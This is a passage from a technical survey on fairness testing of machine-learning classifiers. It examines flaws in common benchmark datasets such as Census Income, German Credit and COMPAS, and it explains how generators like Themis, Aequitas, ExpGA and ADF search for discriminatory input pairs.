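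### What sharing gains and what it costs

Shared datasets mainly help researchers compare a new tool with an old one, even when the old one is hard to obtain. The code for Symbolic Generation was not public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and ran it and ADF on the same networks. I&D adds its method to four existing generators and compares each with its original version. Such experiments need little computing time because the tables are small. Udeshi and colleagues retrained each of their six classifiers in under an hour on a single computer with an ordinary processor.

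Published results are comparable only if they use the same trained model as well as the same dataset. When Agarwal and colleagues ran Symbolic Generation on Bank Marketing with age as the protected attribute, they found one individual discriminatory instance (IDI) among 1,000 generated inputs. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method and found 842 among 1,385. Agarwal and colleagues had tested a logistic regression model, while Zhang and colleagues tested a six-layer network. Differences in the encoding and in the rebuilt code may also have contributed to the gap.

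The main risk is that a tool can look better than it is because it suits a few familiar datasets. The I&D experiments show how strongly the choice of dataset can affect a ranking. They include ADF and EIDIG, a later gradient-based generator designed to run faster. Without I&D's starting inputs, EIDIG found more IDIs than ADF on Census Income, for instance 6,442 against 5,055 with age as the protected attribute. On COMPAS, ADF found between 1.6 and 2.1 times as many as EIDIG, depending on the protected attribute. Across all seven combinations of dataset and attribute, ADF averaged 3,621 IDIs and EIDIG averaged 3,097. Without COMPAS, the averages would have been about 2,990 for ADF and 3,670 for EIDIG.

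Under these conditions, researchers could easily tune a tool to particular tables without noticing, though this does not prove that anyone did. The common tables have at most 20 features, and several studies reuse the same encoding and similar small networks. A generator that changes each code one step at a time may work well on such data and badly on records with hundreds of features or with continuous measurements. Agarwal and colleagues found that their tool, Symbolic Generation, did worse than random testing on one table, Fraud Detection, where it found no IDIs and Themis found three. The difference is too small to mean much, but Fraud Detection is one of the tables that researchers left out when testing later tools.

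A larger selection of tables, like the twelve in the study by Du and Chen, reduces this risk. They classify five of the twelve as finance, and the rest include data on education, crime and healthcare. Their selection still favours established datasets, because they include a table only if more than one peer-reviewed paper has used it. They say this rule excludes less reliable data, but repeated use is weak evidence of reliability. German Credit meets the requirement, yet many of the studies that used it treated sex as a protected attribute even though the data does not reliably record it.

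## Faults in the shared datasets and what can replace them

A pair test does not use the labels in a dataset, so a discriminatory pair is a true finding about the network even if the training data was poor. But faults in the data affect what the finding means. For example, the changed field may not record what its name suggests, or the network may be trained for a task that no organisation has.

### Census Income

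The Adult dataset's documentation mentions only a 1994 census database as the source. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. They rebuilt the dataset from that source with each person's income in dollars, which let them move the income cutoff that separates the two labels.

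The usual cutoff of $50,000 is high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than the cutoff, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A program that predicted a low income for every woman would therefore be right for about 89% of them. An ordinary logistic regression is 92.7% accurate for women and 85% overall, even though models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

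Ding and colleagues then trained decision-tree models at cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000. The gaps between groups varied substantially with the cutoff. Equalising the groups' rates of high-income predictions reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The experiment measured differences between groups and did not count IDIs. However, a pair fails only when its two records fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and a new cutoff moves that boundary to a different part of the population, so an IDI count at $50,000 is probably a poor guide to the count at $25,000.

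The data's age is a weaker objection than it seems, because the disparities also appear in newer data. In the rebuilt 1994 data, the model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. In comparable data from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points. The data's age does limit what a test can show about present-day incomes, and Fabris and colleagues note that the race column still has an outdated category for Asians and Pacific Islanders.

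Two columns need care when a generator changes them. The "fnlwgt" column is a weight that the Census Bureau computed to make the sample representative. Because it is not a property of the person, an IDI found by changing it is hard to interpret. The other column is country of birth. To match it to the survey, Ding and colleagues had to treat people from Russia and Guyana as having an unknown country, and they could not find out why.

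### German Credit

In 2017 Galhotra and colleagues called German Credit "well vetted" because other researchers had used it. A corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit*, appeared in 2019 with a report by Ulrike Grömping on the errors in the old documentation. In the column that combines sex with marital status, single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. The old documentation had presented every code as all-male or all-female.

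This undermines published results on "gender". Zhang and colleagues report 73,497 gender IDIs among 312,919 distinct inputs generated for this dataset. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the column also contains marital status and that they call it gender for simplicity. The counts are still valid as counts of changed decisions, but changing the column's code might only turn a married man into a single one, so the results support claims about personal status, not sex. A tester who uses the old documentation to reduce the codes to "male" and "female" will also count single men as women. Tests on age are unaffected, because age has its own column.

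The old documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, which made it look as if fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The reversal doesn't change which pairs a test finds, but a tester using the old codes would misreport which group the network favours. Even the corrected version contains loan amounts that were transformed with an unknown formula before release, so a tester cannot judge whether a generated amount is realistic.

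### COMPAS

The COMPAS dataset covers only Broward County, Florida, and its labels depend on the police there. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that such data records new arrests, whereas the stated aim is to predict new offences. A network trained on COMPAS therefore learns to predict arrests in that county. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so two people who commit the same offences can end up with different labels.

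The inputs also include past arrests, which are a particular problem for pair tests. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests were a bad sign in a white man but indicated little about a Black man, because the police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. A pair test changes race but keeps the three arrests, which assumes that they mean the same for both men. Like other proxies, arrests can therefore disadvantage Black defendants without producing any discriminatory pairs.

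The COMPAS data also has plainer errors. Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. The dataset therefore includes too many reoffenders, and a network trained on it will probably predict reoffending too often. The race column treats Hispanic as a race and has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders.

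Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use criminal justice data as a general benchmark, partly because readers may mistake the results for findings about criminal justice. They recommend well-designed simulated data instead. A comparison of two generators needs only a network with some IDIs, even if its labels are poor, so either kind of data would work, but simulated data would not risk misleading anyone about real defendants.

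### One name, several datasets

Papers that name the same dataset often use different files. German Credit, for example, circulates both in full and as a balanced sample of 600 records. *Latent Imitator* (2023), which presents a black-box generator, uses 600 records, with 300 good and 300 bad borrowers. The full dataset has only 300 bad borrowers, so the sample must contain all of them and fewer than half of the good ones. Bad loans make up half of the sample but 30% of the full dataset, so a network trained on the sample will probably reject more people than one trained on the full dataset.

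For Bank Marketing, the differences come from two versions of the data and from how researchers treat missing values. One version has about 45,000 records and 16 features. A later one has 41,188 records and adds economic indicators. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training fairer models, uses the later version. *fairret* (2023), a paper on another such method, reports 41,108 records and mentions dropping 80 incomplete ones, which accounts for the difference from 41,188.

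The 30,488 records that Chen and colleagues list are probably what remains of the later version after incomplete records were dropped. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that AI Fairness 360, a widely used software package, supplies its datasets with such records removed. If that explains the count, cleaning removed 10,700 people, or 26% of the data.

| Dataset | Records | Used or listed by | Likely explanation |
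|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Chen and colleagues | Full dataset |
| German Credit | 600 | Zhang and colleagues; *Latent Imitator* | Sample with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers |
| Bank Marketing | About 45,000 | Zhang and colleagues | Version with 16 features |
| Bank Marketing | 41,188 | Han and colleagues | Later version with economic indicators |
| Bank Marketing | 41,108 | *fairret* | Later version without 80 incomplete records |
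| Bank Marketing | 30,488 | Chen and colleagues | Later version without any incomplete records |

Datasets with the same number of records can also differ. Du and Chen use 6,172 COMPAS records. Han and colleagues use the same number, but their version has 405 features after processing, while most testing papers use about 14. Papers also define protected groups differently. *FairRF* (2026), which presents a method for making models fairer, splits the Bank Marketing clients into young and old at 25. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* compares German borrowers aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. Group tests for "age" in two papers may therefore compare quite different people.

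### Labels and sentence pairs in text

Toxicity labels record annotators' judgments, which can be biased. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) showed that annotators in several datasets of tweets were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that models trained on those labels repeated the pattern. A test that swaps group words would miss this, because a comment can be in a dialect without naming any group. If the labels on the Wikipedia and Jigsaw comments have the same bias, a network could pass every swap of "black" for "white" and still flag harmless comments by Black writers.

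Artificial sentences need no toxicity labels, but they have to isolate the difference the tester wants to measure. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four benchmarks made of sentence pairs, which test language models and programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It found that it was often unclear what a pair was supposed to measure, and that many pairs rested on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. The Equity Evaluation Corpus was not among the four, but if swapping a word in one of its sentences changes the sentiment score, that shows only that the network responded to the word. Whether the change would harm anyone depends on what the score is used for.

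### Replacements for the tables

The best-developed replacement for Census Income is Folktables, a free software package that Ding and colleagues released with their critique. It draws on the American Community Survey, a compulsory survey sent to about 3.5 million US households a year. The package defines five prediction tasks, all with columns for age, race and sex. Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 in all. Researchers can also choose other income cutoffs or define new tasks.

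A tester can use the state datasets to check whether a result depends on one population. Ding and colleagues found that one common method for reducing the gap between racial groups cut it by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Models trained in one state and tested in another gave unpredictable results, whereas group gaps were stable from 2014 to 2018. They report no comparable experiment with test generators, but outperforming other tools in 40 states would be much stronger evidence for a tool than outperforming them on a single table from 1994.

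Some of the five tasks are unsuitable for certain tests. Han and colleagues screened datasets by training an ordinary model ten times on each, with different random splits and starting points, and checking whether the gaps between groups were large and stable. The table combines their results, which come from smaller samples, with Ding and colleagues' national figures. The gaps are differences in the rate of positive predictions.

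| Task: predict whether a person | Records, 2018 | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of a decision-tree model | Gap by sex / race, in points | Passed the screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% | 9.1 / 9.8 | Yes |
| Commutes over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.6 / 9.6 | Yes |
| Has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% | 0.6 / 1.4 | No |
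| Has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% | 2.1 / 0.5 | No |
| Lives where they did a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% | 0.2 / 0.1 | No |

The last task also looks like a poor choice for pair tests. A model barely does better on it than giving everyone the same answer, and a network that gave everyone the same answer would have no IDIs. The employment task is different. Its gap in positive predictions by sex is tiny, but its gap in error rates is 10.8 points and hardly varied across the ten runs. A small group gap also does not rule out IDIs, and a dataset on which IDIs are rare could be a useful hard case for a generator.

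Among the older datasets, Census Income and COMPAS passed, but the gaps in German Credit and Bank Marketing varied too much between runs. In German Credit, the gap for sex, an attribute that is really personal status, was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. Bank Marketing received a warning for a gap of 10.9 points with a standard deviation of 4.3. Jigsaw Comments, the only text dataset, passed with a racial gap of 4.6 points and a standard deviation of 2.3, although relative to its size this gap is no more stable than Bank Marketing's. The verdicts are therefore partly judgement calls, and Han and colleagues present them as their own recommendations.

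Instability between training runs can also create apparent unfairness. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), individual models trained on COMPAS had very different error rates for different groups, but combining the predictions of many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. This result concerns group measures, but most fairness testing experiments use a single trained network per dataset, and their IDI counts may also vary between training runs.

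Folktables covers only the United States. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a European alternative using a search engine covering more than 200 fairness datasets. They wanted an openly available tabular dataset, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person. Only three candidates were European. One was too old, and another, the Dutch Census, required approval for access.

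That left Student Performance, which has records of 649 pupils taking Portuguese at two schools in Portugal. It is a weak replacement. The model showed almost no group bias by sex. It showed bias by age, but older pupils have usually failed a year, and many people would consider past failure a fair basis for predicting exam results. Like German Credit, the dataset also has too few records.

### How far testers have switched

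Fairness testing papers had hardly adopted these replacements by 2023. None of the tabular datasets in the survey by Chen and colleagues comes from Folktables, which was almost two years old when they stopped collecting papers. Their list does include Student Performance and the Dutch Census. *Latent Imitator* used the three usual tables on income, credit and bank deposits, plus one on healthcare. More recent testing tools still use the old tables.

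Only some of the wider field has moved away from the old datasets. *fairret* dropped Census Income and German Credit on the advice of Fabris and colleagues and used the Folktables income task instead. Yet *FairRF* and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, both from January 2026, rely on the four old tables. Bao and colleagues blame the review process for much of this, since a paper that leaves out a common benchmark risks rejection. To avoid this, researchers can keep one old table for comparison with earlier tools and base their main claims on newer data.

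### Checks before using a dataset

1. Record the source and version of the file, the number of records and columns, and the share of each label. If the numbers differ from the original documentation, find out which records are missing.
2. Read the code table for each protected attribute. For German Credit, use the corrected version and do not report results for sex.
3. Remove columns that reveal the label or do not describe the person, such as survey weights.
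4. Compare the network's accuracy with that of always giving the commoner answer. Almost no improvement means that the network has learned little. Perfect accuracy suggests that it has memorised the data or that a column reveals the label.
5. If the label comes from a cutoff, repeat the test with at least one other cutoff. Census Income does not contain the dollar amounts this requires, but Folktables does.
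6. Train several networks with different random splits and starting points, and report how much the IDI count varies. If two generators differ by less than that, the dataset cannot show which is better.

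## Generating tests by querying the model

Black-box generators use only a model's outputs, so they can test a neural network behind a web service, as well as models that aren't neural networks. The difficulty is choosing which records to test. Random choice is enough when IDIs are common, but when they are rare, the generator has to use earlier outputs to decide which records to try next.

### Random sampling: Themis

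Themis (Galhotra et al., 2017) needs only a schema, an error margin and a confidence level to estimate two scores. The causal discrimination score is the fraction of possible records that are IDIs. Themis estimates it by filling in every field at random and running the discrimination check to see whether the decision changes. The group discrimination score is the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which groups get the favourable decision. To estimate each group's rate, Themis fixes the protected values and fills in the other fields at random.

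After a minimum number of samples, Themis calculates the error of its estimate and stops once the error is below the chosen margin:

error = z √(p(1 − p) / r)

Here p is the fraction found so far, r is the number of samples, and z depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%). For a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, a score near 50% requires about 660 samples, and a score near 11% requires about 260.

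This rule fails when none of the sampled records is an IDI. In that case p is 0, the formula gives an error of 0, and Themis stops at the minimum with a score of 0. A tester who gets this result should work out what the sample could have missed. If a fraction q of all records are IDIs, n random draws find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

For q = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. So 300 draws without an IDI are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. They do not rule out a rate of 0.1%, because 300 draws would then find nothing 74% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, a 95% chance of finding an IDI takes about 30,000 draws. If the tester treats sex, race and age together as protected attributes, each record needs up to 710 runs, so 30,000 draws need up to about 21 million runs.

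Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose score reaches a threshold. Thirteen attributes form 8,191 possible sets. Adding an attribute to a set can never lower either score, so Themis starts with single attributes and, once a set reaches the threshold, skips every larger set that contains it. If race alone reaches the threshold, Themis can skip the other 4,095 sets that include race.

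With a threshold of 75%, this pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for the causal score and 2,849 for the group score. A few extreme cases dominate those averages, and the geometric means are only 26 and 151. For some classifiers the factor was only 1.2. Pruning helps least on models that discriminate little, because few small sets reach the threshold.

One of the 20 classifiers in the main experiment was a decision tree, a model that classifies a record through a series of questions about it. It was trained on Census Income, and its developers had designed it not to discriminate by sex. Its group score for sex was 0.52%, but its causal score was 11.27%. Changing sex therefore favours one sex in about 5.9% of cases and the other in about 5.4%, so the two effects almost cancel in the group score. When Themis changed sex, marital status and race together, the causal score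 rose to 77.2%.

Some of the results should be treated with caution. For several classifiers, the group score is higher than the causal score by up to 1.7 points. This would be impossible if the scores were exact, so sampling error is the likely cause. The highest score, 98.1% for race and country together, belongs to a standard classifier, although the paper's abstract presents it as a failure of techniques for removing discrimination. This score also conflicts with other results for the same classifier, which scored 0.05% for race and apparently less than 5% for country. With five races, a combined score of 98.1% would require at least 19% for country alone.

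Agarwal and colleagues found a different problem in the Themis code, which generated duplicate test cases and included them in its results. After they removed the duplicates, most runs had about 1,000 inputs left, but one had only 598. Duplicates inflate the IDI count, so testers should count only distinct records.

Themis is the best choice for estimating how common IDIs are, because random sampling gives an unbiased estimate. However, it finds IDIs slowly when a network has few of them.

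### Searching near known cases: Aequitas

Aequitas, a tool by Udeshi and colleagues, also begins with random records in its global phase, but it keeps the IDIs it finds as starting points for the local phase. In the local phase, it takes one of these IDIs, adds 1 to an unprotected feature or subtracts 1 from it, and runs the discrimination check again. It then continues from the changed record, even if that record is no longer an IDI.

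The local phase relies on the model being robust, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. Suppose a network gives a man a score of 0.56 and an otherwise identical woman 0.44, with a cutoff of 0.5. If one more working hour raises both scores by 0.01, they become 0.57 and 0.45, and the new record is also an IDI. If the scores had been 0.503 and 0.497, the same step would have put both above the cutoff, and the new record would not be an IDI. Searching nearby therefore works best where the protected attribute changes the score much more than a single step does.

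How much a step of 1 changes an input depends on the column. It turns a 40-hour week into a 41-hour one, but in a column of coded occupations it replaces one job with another, and the two jobs may have very different scores.

There are three versions of the local phase:

- **Random:** every feature is equally likely to change, and so is each direction.
- **Semi-directed:** Aequitas learns a direction for each feature. The probability of subtracting 1 starts at 0.5. It rises by a fixed amount when subtracting gives an IDI or adding does not, and falls in the opposite cases.
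- **Fully directed:** Aequitas also learns which features to change. After each success, it adds a fixed amount to that feature's probability and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Udeshi and colleagues set both amounts to 0.001. With 12 unprotected features, one success raises a feature's probability from 8.33% to 8.42%. A much larger amount could restrict the search to a few changes and leave some regions unexplored, while a much smaller one would make the directed versions behave like the random one. The learned probabilities also carry over from one starting IDI to the next, where different changes may work better.

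Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the percentage of generated inputs they counted as IDIs. A support vector machine (SVM) is an older type of classifier, and a random forest combines many decision trees.

| Classifier | Random sampling | Aequitas, random | Aequitas, semi-directed | Aequitas, fully directed |
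|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM designed to be fair | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.57% | 1.22% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 2.33% | 2.89% | 6.65% |
| Random forest and decision tree combined | 8.23% | 22.3% | 36.1% | 37.9% |

For the neural network, most of the improvement came from searching near known IDIs, with little further gain from learning which changes to make. Even in the best version, only 2.9% of the inputs were IDIs. Zhang and colleagues say they developed ADF, which uses gradients, partly because earlier generators performed poorly on deep networks.

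The percentages in the table probably include many duplicates. Udeshi and colleagues state that there are 10<sup>6</sup> possible records and estimate that 3.86% of them, about 38,600, are IDIs for the fair SVM. But the fully directed search counted 70.3% of 357,375 inputs, about 251,000, as IDIs. Unless the input space is much larger than they state, most of these must be repeats. The search can easily repeat itself, because adding 1 and then subtracting it leads back to the same record. If the total number of IDIs keeps rising while the number of distinct ones levels off, the search is revisiting records and needs new starting points.

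Aequitas suits a tester who can see only the model's decisions and wants many more IDIs than random sampling provides. It cannot start its local phase until the global phase has found an IDI, and even then it may find few others. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) ran Aequitas for an hour on an SVM trained on Bank Marketing, and only 41 of the 31,276 inputs it generated were IDIs.

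### Solving for new inputs: Symbolic Generation

Steps of 1 reach distant parts of the input space slowly. Agarwal and colleagues' Symbolic Generation makes larger jumps by adapting symbolic execution, a technique for testing ordinary programs. In symbolic execution, the tester runs a program on an input and records the conditions that determined its path, for example x + y > 0 and x − y ≤ 0. Negating the second condition gives x + y > 0 and x − y > 0. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, might return x = 3 and y = 2, which makes the program follow a different path.

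A neural network has no readable conditions of this kind, so Symbolic Generation approximates the network with a model that does. It uses LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, to create altered copies of a record and collect the network's predictions for them, then fits a decision tree to those predictions. The record's path through the tree supplies the conditions, each with a confidence value.

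Suppose the path for a loan applicant is "savings below 500, more than two years in the job, loan shorter than 24 months". The method can use this path in two ways:

- **Undirected search** looks for new regions. It negates one high-confidence condition, keeps those before it and drops those after it. Negating the second condition gives "savings below 500, at most two years in the job", with any loan length.
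- **Directed search** starts once the method has found an IDI and looks for similar ones. It negates one low-confidence condition, which should have little effect on the decision, and keeps all the others.

Neither search changes conditions on protected attributes. The program keeps a list of the paths it has already tried. It gives the highest priority to inputs from the directed search, then to training records, then to inputs from the undirected search. It takes the training records from four clusters in turn so that successive records differ.

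Agarwal and colleagues compared the method with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using logistic regressions and up to 1,000 inputs for each. On average, 30.3% of the method's inputs were IDIs, compared with 6.4% for Themis. The directed search found most of the IDIs, including 597 of the 598 for the combined sex and marital status column in German Credit. The only IDI it found on Bank Marketing was a training record.

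The undirected search found only four IDIs across all 12 combinations, partly because its inputs came last in the queue. When Agarwal and colleagues gave it priority and switched off the directed search, it found 18 IDIs among 999 inputs for age in German Credit. On the smaller census sample it generated only four inputs, because few conditions had high enough confidence to be negated.

The main weakness is that the tree may approximate the network poorly around a given input. The solver then returns records that the network classifies differently than the tree predicts. This can cause the method to miss IDIs, but it does not cause false alarms, because the discrimination check runs on the network itself. A tester can detect the problem by checking whether the tree's predictions often disagree with the network's decisions on the newly solved inputs.

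Finding no IDIs is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. In the one-hour tests by Fan and colleagues, Symbolic Generation found none for sex or race in an SVM trained on Census Income, while Aequitas found 386 and 277. Symbolic Generation was also slower, generating 7,070 inputs in an hour on a neural network with sex as the protected attribute, compared with 85,629 for Aequitas. It queries the model more often than its input count suggests, because every local tree needs extra queries.

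Symbolic Generation is most useful when a few clear thresholds explain the model's decisions and a high success rate matters more than speed. When Fan and colleagues compared four generators on a neural network trained on Bank Marketing, 68.6% of the inputs Symbolic Generation produced were IDIs, the highest rate of the four.

### Evolving records: ExpGA

ExpGA, Fan and colleagues' generator, needs the model's probabilities as well as its decisions. For tabular data, it first uses LIME to rank the features by their importance to each decision. A record becomes a seed if its protected attribute ranks high enough. To set the threshold, Fan and colleagues rank the features for 100 random records and choose a cutoff that the protected attribute meets in about 20 of them. This cutoff can be loose, as in German Credit, where the attribute only had to rank 14th or higher out of 20 features.

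The seeds form the first population of a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly selects, combines and alters candidates. Each generation has four steps:

1. **Score each record.** Its fitness is the difference between the model's probabilities for two versions of the record with opposite protected values.
2. **Select records for the next population.** A record with a fitness of 0.30 is three times as likely to be chosen at each draw as one with 0.10.
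3. **Combine and alter them.** Pairs of records exchange a run of neighbouring fields, and each unprotected field then has a 5% chance of changing.
4. **Run the discrimination check** and save any new IDIs.

Fitness can guide the search before any decision changes. A record with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 is not an IDI at a cutoff of 0.5, but changing another feature could lower both probabilities so that the cutoff falls between them. However, fitness ignores the distance to the cutoff, so a pair at 0.51 and 0.49 has a fitness of only 0.02 even though it is already discriminatory. If average fitness rises while the success rate stays low, the population may be filling with records that have large differences but lie far from the cutoff.

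The published check compares only two protected values. This is enough for sex, but for race or age it will miss some individual discriminatory instances (IDIs) unless the tester tries every value.

Fan and colleagues tested ExpGA on SVMs, random forests and neural networks with five layers of 128 neurons. They ran it for an hour on each of 18 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute, and averaged the results of 30 runs. The mean success rate was 49%. On the Census Income network, with sex as the protected attribute, ExpGA found 141,049 IDIs among 491,323 inputs, a success rate of 28.7%.

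They also replaced the genetic algorithm with random changes but kept the same method for choosing seeds. The success rate then never exceeded 6%, so the genetic algorithm accounts for much of ExpGA's performance. The experiment does not isolate the contribution of the explanations.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that poor explanations can lead to poor seeds. A tester can check for this by comparing the seeds with an equal number of records picked at random from the dataset. If the seeds have neither more IDIs nor higher fitness than the random records, the ranking is not helping. Repeated inputs are another warning sign, since the descendants of a few fit records can take over the population. A short run can also make the method look less effective than it is. On the Bank Marketing network, ExpGA's success rate overtook Symbolic Generation's only when Fan and colleagues extended the run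 from one hour to two.

ExpGA is a good choice when the model returns probabilities and the tester needs a large number of IDIs. If the model returns only decisions, every fitness value is 0 or 1, and the search has no guidance until it finds an IDI. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses probabilities, but to estimate gradients.

### Sampling from an approximation: AFT

*Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2024) again uses decision trees. Its generator, AFT, approximates the model with trees and samples paths through them to produce test cases.

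A tree can mark out whole regions where discrimination is likely. Suppose one path predicts a high income for men who work more than 40 hours a week, and another predicts a low income for women who work more than 35. Both paths cover weeks above 40 hours, so the tree predicts that every record in that range is an IDI. A generator can then draw many different records from the region without moving through it in steps of 1.

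In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, and the IDIs it found were 1.16 times as diverse.

A tree can approximate the network accurately overall and still miss the discrimination. In the Aequitas experiment, about 0.35% of randomly sampled inputs to the neural network were IDIs. A tree that disagreed with that network on 5% of records would be wrong about 14 times as often as an IDI occurred, and it might not use the sex field at all. Two signs of this problem are a tree with no conditions on the protected attribute and a low share of predicted IDIs that pass the discrimination check on the real model. More training data for the tree may help, but a tester should also run a generator that does not depend on a tree.

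AFT is worth trying when a tester has limited time and the model takes tabular data. toda-lab's *AFT* code includes three datasets, 12 trained models and other generators for comparison, including Themis. By default, it runs each test for an hour and repeats it 30 times. It saves all generated inputs in one file and the discriminatory pairs in another, so a tester can remove duplicates and recalculate the success rate. The example output contains five pairs from Census Income that differ only in sex, and the model favours the same coded value for sex in all five.

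### Dividing the work between the two phases

A tester using a two-phase generator has to decide how many starting IDIs to collect and how long to search around each one. Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, tested this trade-off with three gradient-based generators and a fixed total of 100,000 local steps. ADF found 17,694 IDIs when it searched 1,000 steps around each of 100 starting IDIs, and 27,525 when it searched 200 steps around each of 500. The other two generators also found about 1.6 times as many IDIs with 500 starting points as with 100.

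This comparison left out the computation needed to find the starting IDIs, which was small for those generators but can be large for random sampling. At the 0.18% rate that Udeshi and colleagues found for the ordinary SVM, collecting 500 starting IDIs would take about 278,000 random draws, nearly three times the 100,000 local steps that follow.

Quan and colleagues' own black-box generator, GRFT, therefore uses a genetic algorithm for the global phase and simple random steps for the local phase. Unlike Aequitas, GRFT returns to the last IDI whenever a step leads to a record that is not an IDI, so the search stays near IDIs it has already found.

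Using more starting points does not make the generated records more realistic. Du and Chen criticise existing generators for relying mostly on random changes. Changing one field at a time can also easily break the links between features such as age and education. The black-box generator in *Latent Imitator* aims to produce more natural records.

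## Generating tests with gradients

Black-box generators can only try records and observe the outputs, but a tester with access to a network's internals can use its gradients to decide which features to change. ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder), which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2020, does this in two phases. It first searches globally, changing features to push the outputs towards a different decision. In the local phase, it is more likely to change features that barely affect the outputs, so that a discriminatory pair stays discriminatory.

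Two later tools, EIDIG and MAFT, keep this design. EIDIG computes fewer gradients. MAFT estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so it can test a network whose internals are hidden.

### How ADF searches

The global phase takes each seed through these steps:

1. **Choose a seed.** K-means, an algorithm that groups similar records, divides the dataset into clusters. ADF takes seeds from the clusters in turn, as *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* explains, so that successive seeds differ.
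2. **Run the discrimination check.** If the record is an IDI, ADF saves it and moves on to the next seed.
3. **Choose a partner.** Of all the records that differ from this one only in protected attributes, ADF picks the one whose output differs most.
4. **Compute two gradients,** one for the record and one for its partner. Each shows how the loss changes with each feature, and both use the seed's true label.
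5. **Change the features whose gradients share a sign.** ADF adds 1 to a feature if both gradients are positive and subtracts 1 if both are negative. It leaves the other features and all protected attributes alone.
6. **Clip the result.** A value outside a feature's valid range becomes the nearest valid value. ADF then returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds per seed.

Raising the loss on a correctly classified record lowers the probability of the correct label, which moves the record towards the decision boundary, where the network's decision changes.

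The local phase starts from an IDI and a partner that received the other decision. For each unprotected feature i, ADF adds the absolute values of the two gradients, s<sub>i</sub> = |g<sub>i</sub>| + |g′<sub>i</sub>|. It then chooses one feature at random with probability

P(i) = (1/s<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (1/s<sub>j</sub>)

ADF is thus more likely to choose a feature with a small gradient. It adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, clips the result and runs the discrimination check. In the experiments, it made up to 1,000 such attempts around each IDI. Unlike Aequitas, ADF calculates new probabilities for each record.

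### One record through both phases

Zhang and colleagues follow one Census Income record through the whole search, with sex as the protected attribute. Sex is the ninth number in the record (1 for male), and the last two are hours worked per week and native country.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Seed | [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100] |
| Direction of change | [0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1] |
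| After the global step and clipping | [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39] |
| Probability of changing each feature | Hours 0.612, country 0.131, sex 0, and between 0.002 and 0.075 for each of the other ten |
| After one local step | [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 39] |

The seed is not an IDI. Sex has only two values here, so the only possible partner is the same record with 0 as its ninth value. The two gradients give the direction of change, which would lower the fifth feature from 0 to −1. That value is invalid, so clipping returns it to 0. The direction also has a 1 for sex, although the algorithm never changes a protected attribute. This is probably a misprint, and it makes no difference because clipping would turn the resulting 2 back into 1.

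Clipping causes a bigger problem in the country field. The gradient step would have changed the country code by one, but clipping changed it from 100, which marks a missing country, to 39, which is a real country. The gradient at 100 doesn't show how the network behaves about 60 codes away, so this unplanned change may be what made the record an IDI. Clipping also applies to features that the gradient step doesn't change, so any seed with a missing country would get code 39 in its first round. A tester can avoid this by leaving missing values unchanged.

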